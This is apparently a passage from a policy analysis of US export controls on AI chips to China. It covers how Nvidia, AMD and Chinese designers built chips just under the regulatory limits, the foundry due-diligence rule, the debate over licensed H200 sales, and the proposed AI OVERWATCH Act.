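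The silicon Nvidia switched off still counts as area, which helps the chip stay below the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) told exporters to count the whole of any piece of silicon that contains logic, including memory circuits built into it. The H20 has 78 active processing blocks against the H100's 132, a cut of about 40 per cent. Its speed on AI arithmetic is 85 per cent lower, so Nvidia must also have limited how fast each block multiplies. Both changes lower the TPP without shrinking the chip.

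Nvidia kept or improved nearly everything else. The H20 has 96 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100, and its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s rather than 3,350. Nvidia also restored the full link speed of 900 GB/s, because BIS had stopped measuring it. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao) listed that speed while the H20 was still a rumour, although Tom's Hardware expected the new chips to have slower links. The H20 is therefore poor for training large models but good for running them. To produce each new word, a model has to read a large share of its weights from memory, and memory bandwidth often limits the speed more than arithmetic does.

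The L20 and L2 are based on smaller chips that Nvidia also uses in graphics cards. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 on 609 square millimetres, for a density of 3.14, just below the 3.2 line. The L2's density of about 5.2 would put it in the lower tier if its TPP reached 1,600, but its TPP is about 1,544. So each of the three chips is just below a different line in the 2023 rule. SemiAnalysis thought in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that Nvidia had matched the lines perfectly on both speed and density.

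Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until April 2025. A letter it received that month required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had kept these properties when it designed the H20 to stay below the earlier limits. It took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. BIS began granting licences for the chip in August 2025.

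### AMD's MI308 and the gaming cards

Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear its first AI chip designed for China, and that officials had found it still too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD later sold the MI308, a weakened relative of its MI300 series. AMD has said little publicly about the MI308's specifications, so outsiders cannot confidently repeat the H20 calculation for it. Like the H20, the MI308 needed a licence from April 2025, and AMD warned investors that this could cost it up to $800 million.

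The limits leave more room for gaming cards, which only need to stay below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about 10 per cent over, so at the end of 2023 Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D for China. It has about 11 per cent fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,708, but kept the 4090's 24 GB of memory and nearly all of its performance in games.

For the next generation, Nvidia slowed only the AI arithmetic. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, and removing enough cores to get it below 4,800 would have made it noticeably worse for games. The RTX 5090D, which went on sale in January 2025, kept every core and all 32 GB of memory, so a gamer would struggle to notice the difference. Its advertised AI speed is 2,375 trillion operations a second, down from the RTX 5090's 3,352 trillion. Those figures are for 4-bit numbers and include the sparse shortcut, so the TPP is half of 2,375 times 4,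 or 4,750.

### Memory limits and the Blackwell chips

After April 2025, designers also had to account for memory bandwidth, although BIS had not published a threshold. The *Financial Times* reported that Intel had told Chinese customers a chip would need a licence if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 GB/s, its bandwidth to other chips reached 1,100 GB/s, or the two combined reached 1,700 GB/s.

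Nvidia's next products fit those numbers closely. In August 2025 it released a second version of the RTX 5090D, cutting the memory from 32 GB to 24 GB and the bandwidth from 1,792 GB/s to 1,344 GB/s. It was also preparing the RTX Pro 6000D, sometimes called the B40, part of the Blackwell family that followed the H100's. Nvidia gave it ordinary graphics memory in place of high-bandwidth memory, and Reuters reported a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. The chip did poorly because China's internet regulator effectively blacklisted it in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

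The Congressional Research Service also describes plans for a B30 with the same kind of graphics memory and a way to join several chips together. The B30A, which Reuters reported on in August 2025, has a similar name but was a much bigger proposal. Nvidia's B300 consists of two large pieces of silicon, and the B30A would have had one of them, along with high-bandwidth memory and a fast link. Nvidia rates the B300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without the sparse shortcut. Half of that gives:

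7,500 × 4 = 30,000

The B30A was cut down from the B300, but its TPP of 30,000 was still more than six times the top-tier limit and nearly twice the H100's. Nvidia would have needed a licence and political approval to sell it in China. *The Information* reported in November 2025 that the White House had decided not to allow sales. A month later President Trump said he would allow sales of the older H200 instead.

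This table compares the main chips, with the A100 and H100 for reference. It gives figures for the fastest version of each chip. The B30A figures are estimates based on half a B300.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
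| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 48 | 864 | none |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 24 | 300 | none |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 7.7 | 24 | 1,008 | none |
| RTX 5090D (first version) | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 | 1,792 | none |
| B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | over 35 | 144 | 4,000 | 900 |

Chips with no link of this kind can still exchange data through the server's ordinary connections, but much more slowly.

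### Chinese designers and TSMC

Chinese chip designers have weakened their products for a different reason. They can sell any chip at home, but many of them depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, TSMC needs an American licence to make them a chip that exceeds the limits.

Biren, a Shanghai start-up, announced its BR100 in August 2022, two months before the first controls. In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended work for Biren while it checked whether the chip was legal. The *Financial Times* then compared old and new copies of Biren's website and found that the BR100's data rate had dropped from 640 GB/s to 576 GB/s, just below the limit of 600. Biren, like Nvidia, had lowered only one of the two quantities. In October 2023, BIS put Biren on the Entity List, with a version of the foreign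 direct product rule that applies to listed companies. TSMC then needed a licence to make Biren's chips, whatever their specifications.

Two other Shanghai companies, MetaX and Enflame, sent TSMC downgraded designs in late 2023, according to a June 2024 Reuters report that cited unnamed sources. MetaX's weaker chip was the C280, and the company had by then run out of its best one, the C500. Chinese customers were therefore buying deliberately weakened chips from Chinese companies too. The downgrades suggest that the designers preferred a slower chip made by TSMC to a faster one that factories in China might not be able to make in quantity.

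Memory makers can also stay below the limits by changing how they measure their chips. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory (DRAM), recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside the 2022 controls. Those controls applied to factories making memory with a half-pitch (a measure of how closely a chip's features are packed) of 18 nanometres or less. In December 2024 BIS replaced this measure with the area of a memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimetre. It took the values from an industry roadmap, but had to change them six weeks later because the memory that factories actually made did not match the roadmap's theoretical model. The corrected limits covered factories that the December version had missed, though BIS did not say whose factories they were.

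### The foundry rule

A company can also lie about a chip's speed, because TSMC works from the customer's design and often has only the customer's word for how fast the finished product will be. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used other design firms as intermediaries to get its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, formally titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

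In 2023, BIS warned foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS explained in its 2025 rule why this was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits, and the warning did not help foundries check them. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product. Some contracts barred foundries from studying the design files, and BIS thought it was hard to work out a chip's speed from those files anyway.

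So BIS reversed the burden of proof. The rule's presumption that a chip belongs in the top tier applies to any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, which takes in most of the modern logic chips in phones and computers as well as AI chips. A company could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It also temporarily accepted "authorized" designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, provided that no Chinese parent owned them and the foundry reported on them every quarter. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the designer must also attest that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
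- **The foundry's own packaging.** If the foundry packages the chip outside China, it can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Products without high-bandwidth memory get the higher limits that begin in 2027.
- **An approved packaging company.** Any of 24 listed companies can make the same attestation.

BIS chose to count transistors because a foundry and a packager can together check the number without trusting the customer. BIS multiplies the area of the silicon by the number of transistors that the process can fit into each square millimetre, so a designer gains nothing by leaving space empty. The count covers everything in the finished package, so splitting a large chip into several small ones within it does not lower the count.

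This prevents a Chinese designer from using the H20's approach. On a process like the H100's, 30 billion transistors take up about 305 square millimetres. A chip of that size with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of about 5.2, which is inside the lower tier, so an honest designer would have to stay below 1,600, around a tenth of the H100's TPP. If a dishonest designer could give a chip with 30 billion transistors the same proportions as an H100, its TPP would be about 5,900, well over the top-tier limit, and it would still pass the transistor count. BIS wrote that a chip under the transistor limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. That looks too confident to me on the arithmetic alone, though a small chip cannot simply copy a large one's proportions.

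The November 2026 rule partly fixes this. It removes both transistor-count routes for certain designers, and Morrison Foerster notes that this depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The affected places are China and other countries that already faced chip licensing, plus five that the same rule added, including Singapore (이형두, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in a South Korean trade newspaper). According to 이형두, the rule targets Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia that keep a design under the transistor limit and order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

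These companies can now use only the trusted-designer route. A genuine Singaporean start-up can apply for approval, but a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot, because BIS thinks it could come under pressure to give foundries false information. The new rule seems to affect much more than AI chips. Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, which TSMC makes, has 19 billion transistors by Xiaomi's count and would have passed the old test easily. On a plain reading of the rule, TSMC now needs a licence to ship such a chip to its Chinese designer.

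이형두 expects South Korean companies to suffer as well. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are Korean, and smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the routes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the easy terms for authorized designers elsewhere to 31 December. After that, only designers that have applied for approval will keep their authorized status, and only for 180 days from the application.

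### Why products gather just below a limit

Most of these chips finished remarkably close to a line:

| Chip | Quantity | Value | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 (revised) | Data rate, GB/s | 576 | 600 | 4.0% |
| H20 | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.14 | 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP | 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP | 4,708 | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090D | TPP | 4,750 | 4,800 | 1.0% |
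| RTX Pro 6000D | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 1,398 | 1,400 | 0.1% |

Any numerical limit will lead designers to make chips that fall just below it. Buyers want the best chip they can legally get, so a designer that stays well below the limit loses sales to one that goes closer. This is legal, and it does not prove that a limit has failed. The H20 is just below a limit, but it has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, so the limit forced a large cut in what BIS was measuring. The A800 is a better example of failure, because Nvidia escaped the controls by giving up something that many buyers could do without.

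One way to counter redesigns is to limit more features of a chip. In 2023 BIS added a limit on performance density to the one on computing speed, and its 2025 letters added memory bandwidth and link speed. Each addition makes it harder to build a useful chip that stays under every limit, but it also extends the controls to ordinary products. The second version of the RTX 5090D has a quarter less memory than the first, probably because of limits that officials drew up with the H20 in mind.

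BIS can also put a buffer below the main limit so that officials can see what designers are building near it. The lower tier of 2023, which involved advance notice to BIS, was partly such a buffer. But a buffer has its own lower limit, and Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 to fall just below it.

A vaguer standard would be harder to design around. BIS could control any chip that is about as useful for AI as a named one, and the letters partly did this by referring to chips that match the H20. But a company designing a chip needs to know what the limit is. AMD had already built a chip for China when officials told it that the chip was too powerful. Officials can also apply a vague standard differently to different companies, and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

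The foundry rule keeps the performance limits but shifts the burden of proof, so that a doubtful chip needs a licence by default. The November 2026 rule also counts the total computing power in a data centre, not just the speed of each chip, which removes the advantage of buying many small chips. Operators may still arrange their business around that total. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count the sites as one, and to consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese customers separate.

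Some chips that fall below a limit were released before it was set. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, released more than a year earlier, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. AMD cannot have designed the chip to fit this rule, so officials presumably set the limits to include it.

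## The case for licensed sales and cut-down chips

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, accepting much of an argument that American chip makers had made for years. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controls should change as technology does, and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the BIS release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

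Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the argument at greater length in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has five premises:

1. Chinese developers who use American chips and software stay dependent on them.
2. A chip a generation or more behind the best does not threaten the American lead.
3. Sales to China pay for American research.
4. A complete ban gives Chinese chip makers a protected market.
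5. A company that builds a product to a published limit is complying with the law, as the limit invites it to do.

Someone could reject one of these claims and still accept the rest. The case depends most on the claim about older chips, because if those chips do threaten the American lead, the other benefits have to be large enough to justify the risk.

### How much control its supporters want

Some supporters would keep the best chips out of China and sell weaker ones under licence, with conditions and perhaps a cap. Kessler takes this view, and one of his conditions for the H200 is that exporters show their sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. In July 2025, just after the government had agreed to license the H20, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips,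 but wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers got "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that a less capable Nvidia chip could stop Huawei from getting the whole Chinese market.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told senators in May 2025 that she understood the security reasons for controls. But she warned that countries without access to American technology would adopt someone else's, which would then improve through use.

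Others think most chip controls do more harm than good. Huang has sometimes seemed to agree. In Taipei in May 2025 he called the controls "a failure", though a year later he told Patel that nobody was advocating "all or nothing". The Semiconductor Industry Association accepts that national security requires some controls, but it said in October 2023 that overly broad, unilateral ones encourage foreign customers to look for other suppliers.

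Some of the critics do not sell chips. In a January 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Paul Triolo, who spent more than 25 years in the US government and now advises technology companies, and Alvin Graylin, a former technology executive, argued that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies on and that the US and China should cooperate on AI. William Reinsch, who ran BIS's predecessor under President Clinton, has long argued that exports keep high-tech companies healthy and that healthy companies keep the military ahead. He is only partly a critic, because he supports some controls.

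In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers lost a combined $130 billion or so in stock market value, and the economists found no evidence that the suppliers replaced those customers with others in friendly countries. They also suggested that the benefits of the controls might be limited, because China had responded by innovating more and buying more from non-American suppliers. But they did not weigh the costs against the security gains, and they studied controls on many kinds of technology, not just AI chips.

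The two positions lead to different policies. Kessler and Lutnick consider older chips safe to sell because the newest ones are withheld. If Triolo is right that restrictions mainly strengthen Chinese companies, there is also reason to loosen the controls on newer chips and the tools that make them.

### Keeping developers on American chips

Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software. Huang told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that people find it hard to leave a computing system once they have built on it. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run. Huang argued that if developers build those models on Nvidia chips, the models will run best on those chips when companies in India, the Middle East or Africa adopt them.

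So for Huang much of the benefit comes from sales in other countries. Lutnick's remark about addiction concerns China itself, where dependence could give Washington leverage. These aims conflict to some extent. Leverage requires a credible threat to cut off supply, which gives the customer a good reason to develop an alternative.

Patel doubted that selling chips would keep customers loyal. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that selling Teslas and iPhones in China had not stopped Chinese rivals from dominating those markets. Huang replied that switching chips, unlike switching cars, takes a lot of work that most people do not want to do.

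The premise would look weak if Chinese developers could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted and still designed their models around Huawei's, or if a leading model ran about as well on Chinese chips after a few weeks' work. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Such a release would be evidence against him only if DeepSeek could freely buy Nvidia's chips at the time. If it happened during a ban, he could reasonably say that the ban had caused it.

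### Selling older generations

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that America should have "the most advanced, first and most", while its companies sold older generations of chips around the world, according to Prokerala's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer asked whether the country should also sell China nuclear missiles and fighter jets. Huang said no, but added that the older chips were "far inferior" to those in the United States.

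Nvidia plans to release new chips every year, so a chip that is a threat today may be harmless in a few years. This is presumably what Kessler meant by controls that change with technology. A fixed limit would eventually cover chips far behind the best, and American companies would lose those sales for little gain in security.

But a rule about chip generations restricts only quality, and "most" refers to quantity. Huang himself told Patel that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because China has plenty of energy. He also said that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. If he is right, a large enough shipment of older chips could be very useful to a Chinese developer.

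Huang answered that China already has enough computing power to train the models that worry Americans, which is a different argument from saying that older chips are too weak to matter. Patel asked why Nvidia's much better chips would win in China if Chinese companies would do the same things without them. Huang replied that people use what they have when they have no better choice. Nvidia's chips can be much better, and China can still have enough computing power without them, if Chinese chips are good enough but slower or harder to use. In that case, Nvidia's chips do help Chinese developers, and the dispute is about how much.

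It would count heavily against the premise if a Chinese company matched the best American models using mainly chips that Washington had allowed it to buy, or if the gap clearly narrowed after large deliveries. Even a lead of a few months could matter. Patel gave the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic delayed its public release so that companies could fix the flaws first, which was possible only because no rival abroad had a similar model yet.

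### Paying for American research

The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that lost sales mean less research, because by its figures American chip companies spend nearly a fifth of their revenue on research and development. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that a complete ban on chip sales to China would reduce American companies' revenue by 37 per cent and their share of the world market by 18 percentage points. That estimate covered all kinds of chips and predates the AI boom, so it is a weak basis for judging the effect of a ban on AI chips alone. Huang told the senators that more sales also mean more tax revenue, which "will fund more military".

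This argument holds only if Nvidia can't replace lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere. If Nvidia can already sell every chip that TSMC makes for it, a chip withheld from China will go to another customer, and the research budget will hardly change. BIS's condition about manufacturing capacity reflects a related worry that, when supply is limited, sales to China could leave fewer chips for American customers.

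The argument also assumes that research spending depends on the extra money. If Nvidia kept increasing its research spending after its Chinese sales collapsed, that would be evidence against this assumption, at least for Nvidia. The argument is probably stronger for companies that rely more on China. Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, got about 42 per cent of its revenue from China in its 2024 financial year.

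### Competing with Chinese chip makers

A ban on American chips leaves Chinese buyers with Chinese ones. Those sales give companies such as Huawei money for their next designs, and the customers find faults and help improve the software. Huang told Patel that the controls had already accelerated China's chip industry in this way. He compared the controls to the policies that, in his view, had driven American telecoms companies out of most of the world.

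He often cites Nvidia's own losses in China. In October 2025 he said that the company had gone from 95 per cent of the Chinese market to nothing, and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea, Fortune (2025) reported. In December 2026 he told the senators that Nvidia's share was "practically zero". But Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, though it had stopped shipping them by December.

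Huang holds Washington responsible, but Beijing can also protect Chinese chip makers. It has restricted imports of the H200 even though the United States allows the sales, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If Beijing would keep Nvidia out regardless, lifting an American ban would add little competition.

American sales take business from Chinese chip makers only if those companies have spare capacity because customers prefer Nvidia. If they already sell everything they can make, American sales just add to China's total supply. Evidence that Huawei sells out whether or not Nvidia is in the market would therefore badly weaken this premise.

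### Building to a published limit

In November 2022 Nvidia defended the A800 by saying that it met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. On this view, companies may sell chips that stay within the published limit. If officials dislike the resulting chips, they can change the limit, as BIS did a year later. If companies were blamed even when they followed the rules, they would have to guess what officials wanted, and a wrong guess can be expensive, as Nvidia found with the H20.

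Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary when BIS published the 2023 limits, partly agreed. She told Reuters in December 2023 that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful. But earlier that month she had warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit and it still let China do AI, she would control it the next day. The government was therefore encouraging sales of some chips below the limit, but not all of them.

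The rule determines whether a chip is legal, and later discoveries about the chip's usefulness don't change that. If evidence showed that a company knew its chip would defeat the purpose of a limit, or that officials had told it so before it started selling, the company could not claim that the limit had encouraged the product, even though it had complied.

### From the A800 to the H200

Nvidia could defend selling the A800 by arguing little more than that it complied with the export rules. The chip was below the limit, so the company did not have to show that selling it was good for the United States. The same was true of the H20 until April 2025, when the government required a licence for it. Nvidia then had to persuade officials that the sales were worth allowing, and Huang talked more about Huawei, Chinese developers and the size of the market.

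Nvidia did not weaken the H200 for China. Its TPP of about 15,800 is nearly seven times the H20's and far above the 2023 limits, so the sale complies with the rules only once BIS has granted a licence. The case for granting one therefore depends on the claims about dependence, older generations, research and competition.

Huang's principle is that Americans should get the best chips first, but Nvidia opposed a bill that would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks introduced the bill, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks asked why the company had reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against "exactly what you're saying right now". Huang replied that he did not know the details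 of the bill, Prokerala reported.

### Nvidia since November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, The Express Tribune reported. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

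On 22 November, President Trump called for Huang's return, and Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls.

Since his return, Huang has made the same case more cautiously. His *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate committee says that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but it does not ask for permission to sell to China. It adds that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. When Senator Katie Britt asked him for a yes or no on sales to China, he said that older generations of chips should be able to compete around the world. She took that as a yes, but he told her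 it was "more nuanced than that".

Senator Bernie Moreno asked Huang whether he would accept a system that let the Pentagon decide when a chip was old enough to sell abroad. Huang said he would support whatever policy the government set, but that there were always trade-offs and Nvidia's role was to explain the unintended consequences. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that a White House spokesman said afterwards that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies". Huang could agree with that and still want to sell China the H200, because it is an older chip.

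## The case for closing the gaps

The day after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced case-by-case review for the H200 in January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI and China. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the Chinese Communist Party would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia sold it chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, called the new policy a strategic mistake. Others who want tighter limits include John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, several former security officials, and analysts at the Institute for Progress, the Center for a New American Security and the Council on Foreign Relations.

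Meeks and Mast disagree about how far to go. In December 2025 Meeks introduced a bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200, to China and other "countries of concern". Mast advised against selling the H200, but his own bill would not ban its sale, and at the hearing he defended the conditions BIS had set.

Most Americans seem to favour strict limits on the most advanced AI chips. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a Ronald Reagan Institute poll in which 57 per cent supported such limits and 36 per cent opposed them.

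### Total computing power

Most of the limits apply to individual chips, but developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. About four H200s equal one B300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, in total processing performance (TPP). The four H200s use roughly twice as much electricity, but a buyer with money and cheap power can cope with that. Huang conceded much of this when he told Patel that Chinese companies could connect more chips.

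The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2025 that if Nvidia sold China the B30A, the proposed half-size B300, America's advantage over China in computing power added in 2026 could shrink from about 31 times to less than four times. The result depends heavily on how many chips Nvidia sells, which a limit on each chip's speed does not control.

The premise that total computing power is what matters is awkward for its supporters too. The obvious policy would be to cap how much computing power China can buy, and a few thousand of the best chips would do little harm. Most supporters still want to ban the best chips. One good reason is that those chips give more computing power per dollar, so banning them makes a large total more expensive.

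The premise would be wrong if large groups of weaker chips spent so much time exchanging data and recovering from faults that adding more chips barely helped. It would also be less convincing if a Chinese company matched the best American models with a small fraction of the computing power.

### Civilian buyers and the military

BIS will not approve H200 sales to military users. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, told the January hearing that this condition would be very hard or impossible to enforce. He expected the chips to help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare and autonomous drones, among other things. Representative Jim Costa, a Democrat, said the condition "rings hollow" because of China's policy of military-civil fusion.

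A Chinese cloud company could buy chips for an online shop and later use them to run a model for the army without moving them. An inspector who confirmed that every chip was in the right building would not detect the change in use.

But this doesn't show that any particular sale makes much difference to the Chinese military. An army that needs a few thousand chips can probably smuggle them in or use Chinese ones. The Justice Department said in December 2025 that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China, Nextgov reported. The premise is probably strongest for work that needs enormous amounts of computing, such as training a frontier model that is good at cyber attacks. It would be weaker if there were evidence that the military did such work on Chinese chips even when civilian companies had plenty of American ones,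 or if there were a reliable way to monitor what customers run.

### Buying until China can do without

Lutnick hoped Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology. Supporters of tighter limits think Beijing will not let this happen. On the day of the January hearing, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the H200 was not permitted, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when absolutely necessary. If Beijing allows only essential purchases now, it will presumably allow fewer as Chinese chips improve. American sales would then support Chinese developers in the years when they most need help, and Nvidia would lose the market anyway.

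Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia. If he is right, China cannot soon replace the chips that the US withholds.

Another possible explanation for Beijing's behaviour is that it distrusts a supplier that Washington has already cut off more than once. If so, a steadier supply might produce the dependence that Lutnick wanted. The premise would be weaker if Chinese companies that were free to choose kept buying American chips after Chinese ones became as good, or if Beijing cut its support for Chinese chip makers once American supply looked secure.

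### How one gap leads to the next

Moolenaar welcomed BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access as closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). The chips Nvidia designed for China give some support to the idea that each exemption points to the next gap. Nvidia reduced link speed in the A800 and computing speed in the H20, and each time it kept whatever performance BIS was not measuring. Customers who build data centres around a permitted chip also want a successor to it.

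The weakness of this premise is that people also get around outright bans. Smugglers can tell what is valuable without an exemption. If workarounds appeared just as often where BIS had allowed no exemptions, the exemptions would not be the cause. The evidence against the premise would be even stronger if a published limit had stood for several years without anyone designing a chip to fit just below it, but this has not happened with the limits on AI chips.

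### Licences as bargaining chips

In December 2025 Trump announced that the US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales to China. Democrats accused him of using the chips as leverage in trade talks and putting short-term gains ahead of security. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Democratic senators Warren, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim held a news conference in September 2026 to press Trump over his dealings with President Xi.

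When the government earns a quarter of every sale, officials have a financial reason to approve sales that is unrelated to security. If Washington grants a licence in return for a trade concession, Beijing can ask for another licence the next time they negotiate.

The administration kept its ban on Blackwell chips for China, and BIS restricted remote access less than two months after the September meeting with Xi. The strongest version of this premise, that the administration would trade away any control for money or a trade deal, therefore looks wrong. Money and trade talks could still decide the close cases. Refusals of large, lucrative applications on security grounds would be evidence that they don't, but outsiders would rarely see that evidence because licence applications are confidential.

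### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced this bill in December 2025 to give Congress a say over chip exports, as it has over arms sales. The first draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Mast's committee approved an amended version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*). Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a Senate version in April, with Warren among its cosponsors.

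In June, Mast drafted an amendment to add the bill to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) divides data-centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips need a licence and a 30-day wait, while BIS must refuse every licence for "restricted" chips. The covered group includes chips that reach either the 2023 limits or a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, and the bandwidth threshold brings in the H20. The restricted group starts at a TPP of 21,000, or at a performance density of 21 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4, falls outside this group.

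The amendment also restricts any chip that reaches the 2023 limits and first went on the market after 1 January 2026. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell the H200 but not a new chip with the same performance, which removes the usual incentive to design chips just below a limit. The date test does not include memory bandwidth, which leaves a gap for less powerful chips. A new chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 would need a licence but would not be banned. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both groups.

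Before approving a sale of covered chips, BIS would have to send Congress the application. It would also have to certify, among other things, that "verifiable and enforceable" mechanisms ensure that the buyer does not support China's military, even indirectly, and that the sale will not harm America's advantage in total installed computing power. Almost any large sale would reduce that advantage, so officials could approve very little if they read the wording literally, though a loose reading would probably let them approve whatever they wanted.

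Congress could block a sale only by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The President could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with such a resolution, though the threat of one has sometimes led presidents to delay or change a sale. The bill's ban, delay and paperwork would probably have much more effect than the vote in Congress.

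Sacks, then still at the White House, endorsed a complaint that the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China. Representative Darrell Issa, a Republican, told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator" and suggested moving the congressional review to the start of the application process to avoid delaying production. His objection has some merit, because a 30-day wait would add to the 90 days the agencies may already take.

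The amendment would also cancel existing licences and stop BIS from granting new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress an AI strategy. The strategy would have to assess whether China would slow its own chip development if it could buy American chips, so even Mast's bill leaves that question open.

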